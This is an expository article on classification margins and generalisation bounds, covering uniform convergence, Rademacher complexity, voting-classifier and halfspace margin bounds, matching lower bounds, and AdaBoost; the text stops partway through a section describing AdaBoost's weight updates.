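# Classification margins and generalisation bounds: why margin-based worst-case bounds can be loose in practice

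## Margins, test error and what a generalisation bound promises

A classifier is a rule that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of ten kinds of object for a photograph. A learning algorithm builds the rule from a training set of correctly labelled examples, and its users hope that the rule will also work on new inputs. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when this hope is justified. Its typical product is a generalisation bound, a theorem that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the classifier's error on new inputs is at most some stated quantity. Many of these quantities depend on margins, which measure how clearly a classifier separates the right label from the wrong ones. Since Peter Bartlett's work in the 1990s, a series of theorems has linked larger margins to smaller bounds. In practice,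 the bounds are often far above the measured error, and some of them fall while the error rises.

The *training error* of a classifier is the fraction of training examples it mislabels. Its *test error* is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can compute the test error exactly, so experimenters estimate it on examples held out of training. The *generalisation gap* is test error minus training error, so a classifier with 2% training error and 7% test error has a gap of 5 percentage points. The theory assumes that training and fresh examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one at stake in the debate over why large networks generalise.

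### Margins and why they need normalising

The *margin* of a classifier on an example is its score for the correct label minus its best score for any wrong label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

A voting classifier combines the weighted votes of simple rules called base classifiers. Suppose there are three, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two pick the right label and the third picks a wrong one, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If only the third is right and the others agree on a wrong label, the margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With more than two labels, the wrong votes can split. If the first classifier is right and the other two choose different wrong labels, the margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Because the weights sum to one, the margin always lies between −1 and 1.

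Margins contain information that the training error does not. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues combined decision trees on a benchmark called "letter" using AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains each new tree mainly on the examples that were hardest for earlier trees. The training error was already zero after five trees, but the test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five trees to 3.1% after 1,000. Meanwhile, the margin distribution on the training set, which is the spread of margins over all the examples, changed. After five trees about 7.7% of the examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did.

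A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example with label $y$ is $y(w \cdot x)$, which agrees with the general definition if the score of the label −1 is fixed at zero. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $x = (0, 5)$ and $y = +1$, the margin is 20. Doubling the weights to $(6, 8)$ doubles the margin to 40 but doesn't change the sign of any score, so the classifier makes the same decision on every input and has the same test error.

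The raw margin is therefore meaningful only relative to the length of the weight vector. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, and 20/5 = 4 is the distance from the point to the line where the classifier's prediction changes. The doubled vector has length 10, and 40/10 is again 4. Dividing by the length of the input as well gives 0.8, which also stays the same when the units of the data change. A margin rescaled in this way is called a *normalised margin*.

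Deep networks make the problem worse because they multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) study networks whose only nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. In a five-layer network of this kind, doubling every matrix multiplies every score, and hence every margin, by $2^5 = 32$. To normalise, the paper divides each margin by the product of the layers' matrix sizes. But there are several reasonable ways to measure a matrix's size, such as the root of the sum of its squared entries or the spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector), and the choice may change which of two networks has the larger normalised margin.

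Even for a linear classifier, the size of the weights in a bound needs careful interpretation. The support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a raw margin of at least 1, which makes the smallest normalised margin as large as possible. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that one can bound the machine's test error by a formula that grows with the length of this vector, although the error itself does not depend on the length. Halving the vector after training reduces the value of the formula without changing any decision, but the theorem behind the formula then no longer applies, because some margins are below 1. The length was informative only because of how the training rule and the data together produced it.

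### The simplest worst-case bound

Suppose a classifier is fixed before anyone sees the data and is then tried on $N$ examples. It gets each example wrong independently, with probability equal to its test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed fraction of errors differs from the test error by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the difference is therefore less than 1.4 percentage points with probability at least 95%. A test set works because the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the held-out examples.

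Training breaks that condition, because the algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the examples. Suppose there are 1,024 rules that each answer a yes-or-no question by coin flipping, and a training set of ten examples. Each rule gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so on average one rule has a training error of zero. If the algorithm picks such a rule, its training error will be zero but its test error will be 50%.

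The repair is to demand that training and test error be close for all classifiers in the set at once. Whichever one the algorithm picks, the guarantee then covers it. This is *uniform convergence*, and for a finite set the proof takes two lines. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any single classifier has a misleading training error. The probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a step known as the union bound. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the result for a set $\mathcal{H}$ as follows: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the set has

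$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The allowance depends on the size of the set only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the set gets larger. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is 1.4 percentage points for a single classifier and 3.0 for a set of one million.

The same formula gives a useless bound for a neural network. A small image network with 1,649,402 weights, stored at 32 bits each, can take about $2^{52{,}800{,}000}$ settings. With 50,000 training images the allowance is about 19, or 1,900%. Such a bound is called *vacuous*, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. Storing one bit per weight would still give 340%. To get below 100%, the set can hold no more than about $2^{144{,}000}$ classifiers, or roughly three bits of choice per training image.

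Part of the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the classifiers. This overcounts when classifiers fail together, as two settings of the weights that differ only in the last decimal place nearly always do. A standard refinement, which also works for infinite sets, counts the different ways the set of classifiers can label a sample. It summarises them by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. The improvement for networks is limited. In a basic kind of network with $p$ weights, the VC dimension is at most of order $p \log p$, and Zhao observes that the resulting guarantee becomes informative only once there are about as many examples as weights.

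Both versions are *worst-case bounds*. They hold for every distribution of data and for every classifier in the set, including classifiers that no sensible training procedure would return.

### Random signs and random labels

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a set of functions can fit random signs on the actual training inputs. A fair coin toss assigns each input +1 or −1. We then find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with these signs and compute its average of sign times output. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this value over repeated tosses. A set with a single ±1-valued function scores 0, because on average the function agrees with the signs as often as it disagrees. A set containing one such function and its negation scores about 0.008 on 10,000 inputs, and a set that can reproduce any pattern of signs scores 1. Theorems bound the generalisation gap by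 this number plus a small allowance for chance, so a value of 1 gives a bound of at least 100%, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100%.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran nearly this test on real networks. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image networks with the same settings as before. One of these was the 1,649,402-weight network above. Trained on the true labels without the usual measures against overfitting, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Trained on random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. Networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about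 a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the purpose.

The gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels, though the network, images and training method were the same. A bound on the gap that depends only on the set of functions, the images and the number of examples has the same value in both runs. Because it must hold for every distribution, including those where labels are unrelated to images, that value is at least about 90 points. No proof can make such a bound useful for the run with true labels.

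Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment is also evidence against a bound that counts only the part of the set that training reaches. If that part were small, training error would have stayed close to the 90% test error, but it was zero. The experiment does not rule out a bound that counts only the still narrower set of functions that training reaches from correctly labelled data. Sterkenburg and colleagues also stress that the result does not contradict the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap between training and test error if the set is small, a condition that networks do not meet.

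Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that generalisation needs rethinking and points to frameworks that have existed for decades. These give each classifier $h$ a share $P(h)$ of a total weight of one before seeing the data, and replace the logarithm of the size of the set of classifiers with $\log(1/P(h))$. Classifiers with a larger share get a tighter guarantee. If the shares favour short descriptions, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a gap between training and test error of at most about 24 points on 50,000 images. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot compress that far, because the labels alone take some 166,000 bits. Its bound exceeds 100%, which correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights, valid with probability at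 least 95%.

So the random-label result rules out bounds that depend only on the whole set of functions, but not those that also depend on which function training produced. Margin bounds are of the second kind, because margins and weight sizes can differ between training on true labels and training on random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a remark by the mathematician Mikhail Belkin that the experiment does not yet rule out data-dependent bounds such as margin bounds.

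### Size, scaling and direction

People who call a generalisation bound bad may mean that its value is too large, that it changes at the wrong rate as the sample or the network grows, or that it ranks classifiers in the wrong order. A bound can have any one of these faults without the others.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a classical bound proportional to $dh/\sqrt{m}$ for networks of depth $d$ and width $h$ trained on $m$ examples. For five layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 examples, this is about 21, leaving out a constant factor. That is far too large to be useful, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound sensibly halves when the number of examples quadruples, but it is wrong about width. It doubles when the width doubles, whereas wider networks in practice often have a smaller gap between training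 and test error.

Some newer bounds, which depend on the sizes of the weights rather than their number, also scale incorrectly with the sample size $m$. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and found that test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while two such bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At those rates, ten times the data cuts the error to 37% of its previous value and multiplies the bounds by almost five. They used very small training batches, and the bounds scaled better with larger ones.

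The distinction between a bound's size and its trends matters because defenders of loose bounds usually concede that the size is wrong but claim that the trends are right. Schapire and colleagues said their margin bounds were too loose for practical quantitative predictions, and offered them as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves. That is a reasonable position, and better constants may one day shrink a bound a thousandfold. But constants cannot correct how a bound scales or whether it rises and falls with the error, and a qualitative explanation depends almost entirely on these. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list closeness to the true error as only one of seven things to ask of a theory, along with correct trends with the difficulty of the data, the sample size, the architecture and the training algorithm. A held-out test set estimates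 the size of the error very well but, as Dziugaite and colleagues remark, gives almost no insight into why the classifier works.

Farhang and colleagues produced networks with larger normalised margins but far worse test accuracy than others. According to the review of earlier work in *Bound to Disagree* (2026), norm-based bounds are mostly vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation.

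### What a wrong direction implies

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on test error, so a classifier with a lower bound can still have a higher test error. Suppose classifier 1 has a test error of 4% and a bound of 60%, while classifier 2 has larger margins, a bound of 40% and a test error of 9%. Both bounds hold, but they rank the two classifiers in the wrong order.

The pair does establish something about looseness, however. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the bounds and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the test errors. The larger margins of classifier 2 give it the lower bound, so $B_1 \ge B_2$. The theorem gives $B_2 \ge e_2$. Hence $B_1 \ge B_2 \ge e_2$, and subtracting $e_1$ from both ends,

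$$B_1 - e_1 \ge e_2 - e_1.$$

The bound on classifier 1 is therefore slack by at least the difference in test errors, which is 5 points here. The actual slack in the example is 56 points. The argument implies nothing about the slack for classifier 2.

The argument is useful because we don't have to compute the bound, only know that it is lower for classifier 2. This is true if the two classifiers differ only in their margins and the bound decreases as margins grow. If they also differ in training error, sample size or the richness of their base classifiers, we need to check the inequality $B_1 \ge B_2$. Test errors are also estimates, and with 10,000 held-out examples each can be off by 1.4 points, so a measured difference of less than about 3 points may be noise.

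Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, use nearly the same chain of inequalities to show that looseness is inherent in a wide family of bounds. Their argument applies to any bound computed from only the training set and the learned classifier, as margin bounds are. For any such bound, one can define an algorithm that returns the classifier with the lowest bound among all those with zero training error. If the set of functions is so rich that no algorithm can learn every rule in it from the available sample, then for some true rule this algorithm returns a classifier with a large test error. To be valid, the bound for that classifier must be at least as large as its test error. The true rule also fits the training set, and the algorithm chose the lowest bound, so the bound for the true rule is at least as large, even though its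 test error is exactly zero. A bound that places no restriction on the data must remain valid in the bad cases, so it has to be loose in any good cases that cannot be told apart from them using the training set and the classifier.

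## Proofs for voting classifiers and linear separators

In the mid-1990s the standard bounds for neural networks required at least as many training examples as weights, yet networks often performed well with far fewer. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, traced the mismatch to the VC dimension, which counts a labelling even if the scores that produce it are tiny. A network that trains well usually classifies most of its training examples correctly by a clear margin. Bartlett therefore used the *fat-shattering dimension* at scale $\theta$, which is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every way while keeping each score at least $\theta$ above or below a reference level fixed for that point.

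The set of two-layer networks with any number of hidden units has infinite VC dimension, but if the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $A$, its fat-shattering dimension at scale $\theta$ is at most of order $A^2 n/\theta^2$ for $n$ inputs, ignoring logarithms. Extra hidden units let the network fit more labellings, but only with scores smaller than $\theta$.

Write $L_\theta$ for the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$, and $m$ for the number of training examples. With two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, the margin is the label times the score. Bartlett proved that for a margin $\theta$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the set has

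$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(d\,\ln\frac{50em}{d}\,\log_2(1250m) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\theta/16$. Good training makes the first term small. A network that hits targets of $\pm 1$ with an average squared error of 0.01 has a margin below 0.5 on at most 4% of its examples. The second term is another matter. With $d = 100$ and 100,000 examples it is about 0.80.

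For deeper networks, Bartlett required the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights to sum to at most $A$. At a fixed margin, the second term for $\ell$ layers is then of order $(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$, where $c$ is a constant and further logarithms are omitted. The term does not depend on the number of units, but it depends steeply on depth. With five layers the exponent is 15, so doubling $A$ multiplies the term by 32,768. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small. The journal version is Bartlett (1998), *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*.

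### Replacing a large vote by a small one

A voting classifier is a two-layer network whose output weights sum to one, so Bartlett's theorem covers it. Schapire and colleagues found a more direct proof and a slightly better bound. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of base classifiers, each of which outputs $+1$ or $-1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every weighted vote over $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies, for every $\theta > 0$,

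$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \theta^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\theta^2 m}}\right).$$

The number of voters does not appear in the bound. The theorem was designed to leave it out, because the vote in the "letter" experiment had more than two million decision-tree nodes after 1,000 rounds. An earlier analysis by Freund and Schapire included that number and predicted that the test error would eventually rise. In the new bound, extra rounds can change only $L_\theta$, which falls as margins grow.

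The proof uses the fact that a vote with large margins behaves almost like a much smaller vote. Let $f$ be the full vote, with its weights treated as probabilities. Suppose we draw $N$ base classifiers independently, with replacement, and let $g$ be their plain average. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $N = 10$, the draw might pick the first classifier six times, the second three times and the third once, so that $g$ has weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For any input $x$, the expected value of $g(x)$ over the random draw is $f(x)$.

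On a single example, $g$ is the mean of $N$ independent values of $\pm 1$ whose expectation is $f$. By Hoeffding's inequality, $g$ exceeds $f$ by more than $\theta/2$ with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$, and falls below $f$ by more than $\theta/2$ with probability at most the same amount. If the full vote is wrong on a fresh example, its margin there is zero or less, so the small vote's margin is at most $\theta/2$, except with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. On a training example where the full vote's margin is above $\theta$, the small vote's margin is above $\theta/2$, again except with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$.

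It remains to compare the small vote's margins on training and fresh examples, and here counting works. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|^N$ small votes. The margin of a small vote can take only $N+1$ values, so only $N+1$ thresholds matter. The union bound over all of these, and over every choice of $N$, gives

$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + 2e^{-N\theta^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{N(N+1)^2|\mathcal{H}|^N}{\delta}}.$$

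A larger $N$ makes the small vote approximate the full vote more closely but increases the number of possible small votes. Schapire and colleagues set $N$ to $(4/\theta^2)\ln(m/\ln|\mathcal{H}|)$, rounded up, which makes the exponential term about $2\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{H}|/m}$ and gives the theorem. The margin enters only through $N$, the number of draws, which quadruples when $\theta$ is halved.

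### The size of the voting bound

For large samples, the two terms after $L_\theta$ sum to about $\sqrt{2\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(m\theta^2)}$. The table compares this leading term with the exact sum for a million base classifiers, $\theta = 1/4$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Training examples | Draws $N$ | Leading term | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 275 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 422 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
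| 100,000 | 569 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 717 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem allows a test error of more than 60%, worse than the 50% of random guessing, even if every training margin exceeds 1/4. The proof uses a union bound over as many as $10^{2532}$ small votes.

Larger margins tighten the bound, but not enough. After 100 trees, every training margin in the letter experiment exceeded $\theta = 1/2$. At that $\theta$, the leading term for 10,000 examples is 0.32, about ten times the final test error of 3.1%. This calculation assumes a million base classifiers, but there are far more possible decision trees, so the term should be even larger.

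Schapire and colleagues called their bounds "very loose", wrote that they become meaningful only for training sets in the tens of thousands, and named finding tighter ones as an important open problem. Their version for infinite sets of base classifiers is looser still. It replaces $\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ with $d\ln^2(m/d)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base set.

### Linear classifiers and sharper bounds

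For a linear classifier, the corresponding quantity is the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt{m}$. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, credit the first such theorem to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, whose version had an extra factor of $\ln m$. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, removed this factor with a short argument.

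Suppose the weight vector has length at most $W$ and every input has length at most $R$. Let $\sigma_i$ be the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. For given signs, the weight vector that correlates best with them points along the sum $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, and its correlation is $W/m$ times the length of that sum. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared length of the sum is at most $mR^2$. The complexity is therefore at most $WR/\sqrt{m}$, however many dimensions the inputs have.

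To get from scores to errors, Bartlett and Mendelson used a cost that equals 1 for margins of zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\theta$. This cost is never below the error indicator, and its average on the training set is at most $L_\theta$. Its slope, $1/\theta$, multiplies the complexity. For a margin fixed in advance, the result is

$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + \frac{4WR}{\theta\sqrt{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

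The middle term is 4 divided by the product of the normalised margin and $\sqrt{m}$. At a normalised margin of 0.1, it is 0.40 for 10,000 examples and 0.13 for 100,000. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 16 million examples.

The same method extends easily to votes. A vote's agreement with random signs is the weighted average of its members' agreements, so no vote agrees better than its best member. The set of all votes therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the base set, and the $\ln m$ disappears from the bound.

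It is less clear whether the new term is numerically smaller. For a million base classifiers, $\theta = 1/4$ and 100,000 examples, it is at most 0.27, against 0.23 from the 1998 formula, because the newer formula has a larger constant. The newer formula gives a smaller value only beyond about 20 million examples. Textbook versions have since halved the constant, which brings the term to about 0.14.

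Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, used a similar approach that lets the user choose $\theta$ after seeing the data, which loosens the bound only slightly. They also reduced Bartlett's factor for deep networks from order $A^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}$ to order $A^{\ell}$, and the dependence on the margin from $1/\theta^{\ell}$ to $1/\theta$. For five layers, doubling $A$ multiplies the term by 32 instead of 32,768. The spectral bound for modern networks measures weight size differently.

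They then proved that, for function sets in general, $1/\theta$ is the best possible dependence on the margin $\theta$. Their example is an infinite list of functions, where a fair coin flip decides whether each function is right on each example, so every function has a test error of 50%. The $k$-th function has scores of size $1/\sqrt{2\ln(k+1)}$. The first $2^m$ functions, or a few times that many, will very probably include one that is right on all $m$ training examples, with margins of about $0.85/\sqrt{m}$. The complexity of the whole list is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so complexity divided by margin stays constant as $m$ grows. If $1/\theta$ were replaced by a function that grows more slowly as $\theta$ shrinks, the bound would fall to zero and be false, because the test error stays at 50%.

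This example does not exclude better rates in $m$ under extra conditions. Suppose every training margin exceeds $\theta$. Leo Breiman showed in 1999 that the square root in the voting bound then disappears, which leaves a term of order $\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\theta^2 m)$. In the running example with 100,000 examples this is 0.025 before its constant. Breiman used the result to motivate arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that maximises the smallest margin. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou joined the two cases in 2013 in what is known as the *k-th margin bound*:

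$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + O\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|\ln m}{\theta^2 m} + \sqrt{L_\theta\cdot\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|\ln m}{\theta^2 m}}\right).$$

This is Breiman's bound when $L_\theta$ is zero, and it has the form of the 1998 theorem when $L_\theta$ is a fixed share of the examples.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko obtained another kind of fast rate for simple base sets. If the base set has VC dimension 2 and all training margins exceed $\theta$, their bound is of order $(m\theta)^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/(\theta\sqrt{m})$. At $\theta = 0.1$ and 100,000 examples, these are 0.002 and 0.03, again ignoring constants. For a base set of dimension 20, their bound shrinks as $m^{-0.51}$, barely faster than $m^{-1/2}$, so rich base sets gain almost nothing.

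### Data on which the bounds are nearly exact

An upper bound alone cannot show whether a better proof would give a smaller bound. That requires a lower bound, which shows that the error really is that large on some data distribution. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved the first such lower bounds for voting classifiers in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*.

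Their first theorem fixes a margin $\theta$ below 1/40, a size for the base set, a large enough $m$ and a share $\tau$ of at most 49%. For any learning algorithm, there is then a distribution such that, with probability at least 1/100, some vote has a margin of at least $\theta$ on all but a share $\tau$ of the training examples, and yet the classifier that the algorithm returns has a test error of at least $\tau + \Omega(q + \sqrt{\tau q})$. Here $q$ stands for $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\theta^2 m)$, and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor, as $O$ does in an upper bound. Apart from logarithms of $m$, this lower bound matches the k-th margin bound with $\tau$ in place of $L_\theta$.

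The construction for $\tau = 0$ uses a set of about $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\theta^2$ points. One point has nearly all the probability, and each of the others has probability $1/(10m)$. A coin flip fixes the label of each rare point. A sample of $m$ examples misses any given rare point about 90% of the time, and no algorithm can beat guessing on a point it has not seen. The expected error is therefore about $0.045\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\theta^2 m)$. The set also has to be small enough for votes over $\mathcal{H}$ to fit any labelling of the sample with margin $\theta$, which limits its size to about $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\theta^2$.

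The square-root term requires noisy labels. If a point's label is $+1$ only slightly more often than $-1$, an algorithm must see the point many times to learn which label is more common, and it usually sees rare points too few times.

A second theorem recovers the missing $\ln m$ in the first term by letting an adversary pick the vote after seeing the sample. A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If the probability is spread evenly over $u$ points, a sample of $m$ misses a share of about $e^{-m/u}$. Choosing $u$ so that the sample misses $k = \ln|\mathcal{H}|/\theta^2$ points gives $k/u = e^{-m/u}$, or equivalently $k/u = (k/m)\ln(u/k)$. A vote that is right with margin $\theta$ on every point in the sample and wrong on the missed ones has test error $k/u$. The factor $\ln(u/k)$ grows with $m$, and no bound that covers every vote with good margins can avoid it.

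Grønlund and colleagues did the same for linear classifiers in 2020, and also improved the upper bound. Their proof of the upper bound has the same structure as the voting proof. A random matrix projects the weight vector and the inputs into $k$ dimensions, nearly preserving the scores. Random rounding then moves the projected weight vector to a grid with about $e^{ck}$ points, where $c$ is a constant, and a union bound covers the grid. A coarse approximation is enough when the margin is large, so $k$ can be small whatever the original dimension. When every training margin is at least $\theta$, their upper and lower bounds are both of order $R^2\ln m/(\theta^2 m)$ for weight vectors of length 1. A gap between the bounds remained when some margins were below $\theta$.

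Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed it. A halfspace is the region on one side of a linear boundary, and the word also serves as a name for the classifier. For weight vectors of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every halfspace satisfies, for all $\theta$ between $1/\sqrt{m}$ and 1,

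$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + c\left(\sqrt{L_\theta\left(\frac{\ln(e/L_\theta)}{\theta^2 m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right)} + \frac{\ln(e\theta^2 m)}{\theta^2 m} + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

This matches the 2020 lower bound up to the constant $c$ for every value of $L_\theta$. If all margins are at least 0.1 and there are 100,000 examples, the third term in the formula is 0.008 before applying the constant.

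Larsen and Schalburg improved the bound by keeping terms that earlier proofs discarded. A rounded classifier may have a large margin on an example that the original misclassifies, and earlier proofs add the probability of this event to the bound. But rounding has this effect at nearly the same rate on training examples as on fresh ones, so most of it cancels. Accounting for this cancellation allowed them to round more coarsely.

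Later that year, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) applied the same idea to voting classifiers in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. They start from the 1998 proof and restore the two negative terms that Schapire and colleagues had dropped. The resulting bound matches the lower bound except for extremely large samples. They concede that the improvement over the k-th margin bound is small, at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

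Base sets of finite VC dimension $d$ took a little longer. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, came within a doubly logarithmic factor of the lower bound. In July 2026 Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, removed that factor for the case in which all training margins are large, and so settled the worst-case error of AdaBoost itself. Suppose that in every round the base learner beats random guessing by at least $\gamma$, so that its weighted error is at most $1/2 - \gamma$. After $(\ln m)/\gamma^2$ rounds, all of AdaBoost's training margins exceed $\gamma/2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 100,000 examples, that takes about 1,150 rounds. The test error is then of order

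$$\frac{d\,\ln(m\gamma^2/d)}{m\gamma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

and there are distributions on which AdaBoost does no better, up to a constant.

Høgsgaard's proof compares the training set with a smaller, imaginary second sample that the vote gets entirely wrong. Few ways of dividing the examples between the two allow a vote to be clearly right on the training set and wrong on all of the second sample, and this removes the extra factor. The idea arose in conversations with ChatGPT 5.5, whose contribution Høgsgaard calls significant.

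The remaining logarithm comes from AdaBoost and random samples, and other methods can avoid it. Høgsgaard notes that the best possible boosting method, which does not return a plain vote over the base classifiers, has an error of order $d/(m\gamma^2)$ plus the confidence term. Choosing a vote to get the best margin guarantee is therefore not optimal on worst-case data.

*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) addresses the related question of how many points one must select from a large set so that every halfspace containing a share $\varepsilon$ of the set, with a margin, contains a selected point. A careful selection needs a number of points proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, in any dimension. By the 2020 lower bound, independent random draws can still need an extra factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Training examples are random draws, so a margin does not remove the logarithm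 for them.

### Why a better proof cannot help on easier data

A matching lower bound shows that some distribution attains the upper bound up to a constant, but the upper bound can still be far above the error on the data at hand. Suppose two problems have the same sample size, base set size, margin $\theta$ and share $L_\theta$. A bound that depends only on these numbers has the same value for both. If one problem is the construction with rare, randomly labelled points, the bound must be large enough to cover the error there. It is therefore just as large for the other problem, even if that problem consists of well-separated photographs that the classifier almost always labels correctly. A new proof cannot remove this slack unless the bound also depends on some quantity that differs between the two problems.

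Gastpar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a much wider family of bounds. The lower bounds for margins are narrower in scope but give the exact rate.

The lower bounds do not determine the constants. The simple construction has an error of $0.045\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\theta^2 m)$, so an upper bound of $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/(\theta^2 m)$ would match it up to a constant factor but be about 22 times as large. Better constants may therefore remove some of the slack, on hard data as well as easy data.

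Experiments on boosting suggest that ordinary data are much easier than the worst case. Koltchinskii and Panchenko ran AdaBoost on real data sets and on an artificial problem, with intervals on a line, where they could compute the true error. Their theorem leaves the constant unspecified. With the constant set to 1, the bound curves stayed above the true error and were closer to it than earlier bounds, and they stayed above it even for rates faster than the theorem permits. Koltchinskii and Panchenko suggest that AdaBoost returns votes from a small part of the set of all votes, while the theorem has to cover the whole set. *Bounding the generalization error of convex combinations of classifiers*, by Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Lozano, adds an "approximate dimension" to the bound, which reflects how many base classifiers matter in a vote.

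Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen helped to prove in 2019 that the k-th margin bound is nearly tight for some distributions. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020), they tested the bound on gradient boosting, the family of methods behind most current software for tabular data, and found that it could not explain how well the best gradient boosters perform. They then proved a more refined margin-based bound, which they report does explain this performance.

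## Boosting experiments that raised margins and test error together

Schapire and colleagues proved their 1998 theorem to explain the behaviour of AdaBoost, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had introduced a few years earlier. Soon afterwards, Leo Breiman built a close variant that produced larger margins than AdaBoost but made more mistakes on test data. Researchers argued over this result for many years, and their work on it led to several of the sharper voting bounds.

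### How AdaBoost raises the smallest margins

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight, which starts at $1/m$. In round $t$ it trains a base classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples and computes the classifier's *edge* $r_t$, which is the total weight of the examples that $h_t$ gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. The classifier then receives the voting weight

$$\alpha_t = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t}.$$

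AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example that $h_t$ got wrong by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and the weight of each example it got right by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescales the weights to sum to one. After the last round, it divides the voting weights $\alpha_t$ by their sum.

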